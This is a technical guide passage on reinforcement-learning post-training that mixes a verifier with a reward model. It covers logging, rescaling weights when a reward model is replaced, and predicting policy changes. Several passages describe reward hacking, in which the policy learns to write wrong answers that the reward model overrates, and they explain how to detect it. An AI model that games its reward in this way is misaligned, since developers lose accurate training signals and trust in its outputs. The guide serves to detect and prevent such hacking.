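The model with the middle correlation produced the least accurate policy. With 500 test problems, differences of this size could be noise. The check is better suited to rejecting a poor reward model than to choosing between two similar ones.

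### What to log during training

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a book about failed runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. It advises checking the reward's separate components first when this happens. Most problems with a mixture show up in four quantities.

**The spread of each reward within groups**, together with the coefficients, gives the effective weights. A fall in the verifier's spread may only mean that the policy now solves most problems. A rise in the score's spread gives the reward model more influence in a plain sum.

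The developer should track the correlation between the final advantage and the verifier's reward within groups that contain both correct and wrong responses. This correlation reflects the whole advantage calculation, including length penalties and any normalization. If it falls, other rewards have gained weight or disagree with the verifier more often.

**The share of correct-wrong pairs in which the wrong response has the higher advantage** must be zero if the run uses HERO with α + β below 1, or GDPO with w_m below its limit, and no other reward enters the sum. In those setups, a nonzero share indicates a bug. In a plain sum, the share measures how often the reward model score outweighs the verifier's reward. Reading a few dozen of these pairs will show whether the verifier rejected a correct answer or the reward model overrated a wrong one.

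**The share of uniform groups.** In the main experiments of Agnihotri and Kapoor, 57% of all groups of eight were entirely correct or entirely wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of verifier errors, notes that such groups are common even with a correct verifier, so a high share does not prove a fault. The two kinds need to be counted separately because more all-correct groups usually mean progress, while a sudden rise in all-wrong groups may come from harder prompts, a collapsing policy or a program that no longer finds the final answer.

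These logs show that the balance has shifted, but a change of units and exploitation of the reward model can look the same in them. The fixed set and accuracy on held-out problems distinguish the two. The table assumes w_v = 1, w_m = 0.5, a plain sum, groups with half their responses correct, and normally distributed scores. In the middle column, someone has loaded a reward model checkpoint whose scores are four times as large. In the last column, the reward model is unchanged, but the policy has learned to write wrong answers that the reward model scores too highly.

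| Quantity | Start of training | Change of units | Exploitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score spread within groups, current responses | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Score spread within groups, fixed set | 0.8 | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| AUROC, current responses | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.50 |
| Correlation of advantage with verifier reward | 0.90 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| Pairs with the wrong response ahead | 0.2% | 9% | 33% |
| Accuracy on held-out problems | 60% | 60% at first | 48% |

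After a change of units, dividing w_m by 4 restores the old balance. This doesn't fix exploitation, which requires the developer to return to an earlier checkpoint of the policy, limit the score's influence or retrain the reward model. A wider spread of scores on current responses is harmless if the scores on the fixed set are unchanged and both AUROC and held-out accuracy have held up or improved. In that case, the policy is writing more varied responses.

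Held-out accuracy is noisy, so a small drop isn't enough reason to investigate a run or replace the reward model. When Agnihotri and Kapoor evaluated the same checkpoint twice on MATH500, with four answers per problem, they got 74.85% and 73.90%. They also scored answers against the answer key in every run, giving that score zero weight where it wasn't the reward. A developer can do the reverse and log the reward model's score while training on the verifier alone, to see how the score behaves before it influences training.

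These logs can't be used to detect wrong answers that the verifier accepts. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, show that the information available during training is in general not enough to detect them, so someone has to audit a sample of accepted responses by other means. It is sensible to start with the highest-scoring responses, because *Exploring Data Scaling Trends and Effects in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) found that reward hacking became more frequent and more severe as scores rose.

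### Replacing the reward model midway

A developer may want a new reward model even if nothing has broken, because the old one becomes less accurate as the policy changes. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that more data from the starting policy doesn't solve this. The following steps keep a replacement from accidentally changing the balance of rewards.

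1. Add responses from the current policy to the fixed set, about 16 per prompt, and score the whole set with both reward models.
2. Match the spread within groups on the current policy's responses:

   new w_m = old w_m × old spread / new spread

When a new reward model replaces an old one, w_m needs rescaling so that the score contributes as much as before. If the old scores have a standard deviation of 0.8 and the new ones 2.0, a w_m of 0.5 becomes 0.2, and the score still contributes 0.4. Every other constant in score units also needs converting, including clipping bounds and fixed values for unfinished responses. If the old scores average 3.0, a fixed value of −1 is five standard deviations below the mean, so if the new scores average −1.0, the equivalent is −1 − 5 × 2.0 = −11. The two models can then be compared by computing the advantages on the saved groups with each and checking,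 separately for each type of prompt, the correlation with the verifier's reward and the share of pairs with the wrong response ahead. Any running averages of the scores need restarting, and the old model's scores should still be logged at zero weight.

*Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), a survey, recommends versioning the normalization scheme together with the reward model. This makes it harder to use a new model with old normalization constants by mistake.

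The fourth step is necessary because two sets of scores can have the same mean and spread but affect training differently. Suppose the old model contributes 0.4 to four of the eight responses in a group and −0.4 to the other four. A wrong response can gain at most 0.8 on a correct one, which is less than the verifier's reward of 1 for a correct answer. The new model contributes 1.06 to one response and −0.15 to the other seven. The mean is still zero and the spread is still 0.4, but if the high-scoring response is wrong, its total is 1.06 and every correct response gets 0.85. With heavy-tailed scores like these, wrong responses can get higher totals than correct ones in a few groups while the averages look the same.

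Matching the overall spread can also hide differences between prompts. Suppose the old model's scores have a spread of 0.8 on both algebra and geometry problems, and the new model's have 0.4 on algebra and 2.8 on geometry. If the prompts are split evenly, the new model's overall spread is √((0.4² + 2.8²) / 2) = 2.0, so w_m is again 0.2. When half the responses are correct, the verifier's effective weight is 56% on both subjects with the old model, but 86% on algebra and 47% on geometry with the new one. Standardizing the score within each group would remove this difference and also limit the outlier.

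If the two models' advantages still differ after such corrections, the developer should compare how they rank the responses. The new model is meant to rank responses differently, but this also changes what the policy will learn to do. To predict the change before training, Wang and colleagues take a feature such as length and compute its covariance with the difference between the new and old scores among responses to the same prompt. If scores rise most for longer responses, the policy will probably learn to write longer ones.

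Researchers tested the method by replacing a small reward model partway through training with three that had learned from more data. The method correctly predicted the direction of all seven changes for which its forecasts agreed across the three starting policies, and it explained 66% of the variation in the changes after 200 steps. With GRPO, they first divided each score by its spread within the prompt. A natural way to extend the method to a mixture is to use the difference between the new and old total rewards, although their experiments had no verifier.

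Their results also show why a developer shouldn't reuse the old constants. They standardized every reward model with the original model's mean and standard deviation, but the score spreads of the versions they had altered still differed by a factor of up to 1.56. In the example above, that factor would reduce the verifier's effective weight from 56% to 44%.

A short trial run may not settle whether the new model is better. Wang and colleagues ranked their altered reward models by how far the policy's score rose above its quality, as measured by two stronger reward models. The ranking after about 25 steps had largely reversed by step 200, and this also happened when they repeated the experiment with equal starting spreads. The policy moved furthest from its starting point when trained with reward models that gave less credit for headers. The three real replacements kept their order, but none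 had reduced the reward for headers. If the new model penalizes something the policy does often, the developer should therefore track the KL divergence from the policy at the time of the switch and repeat the covariance calculation at later checkpoints.
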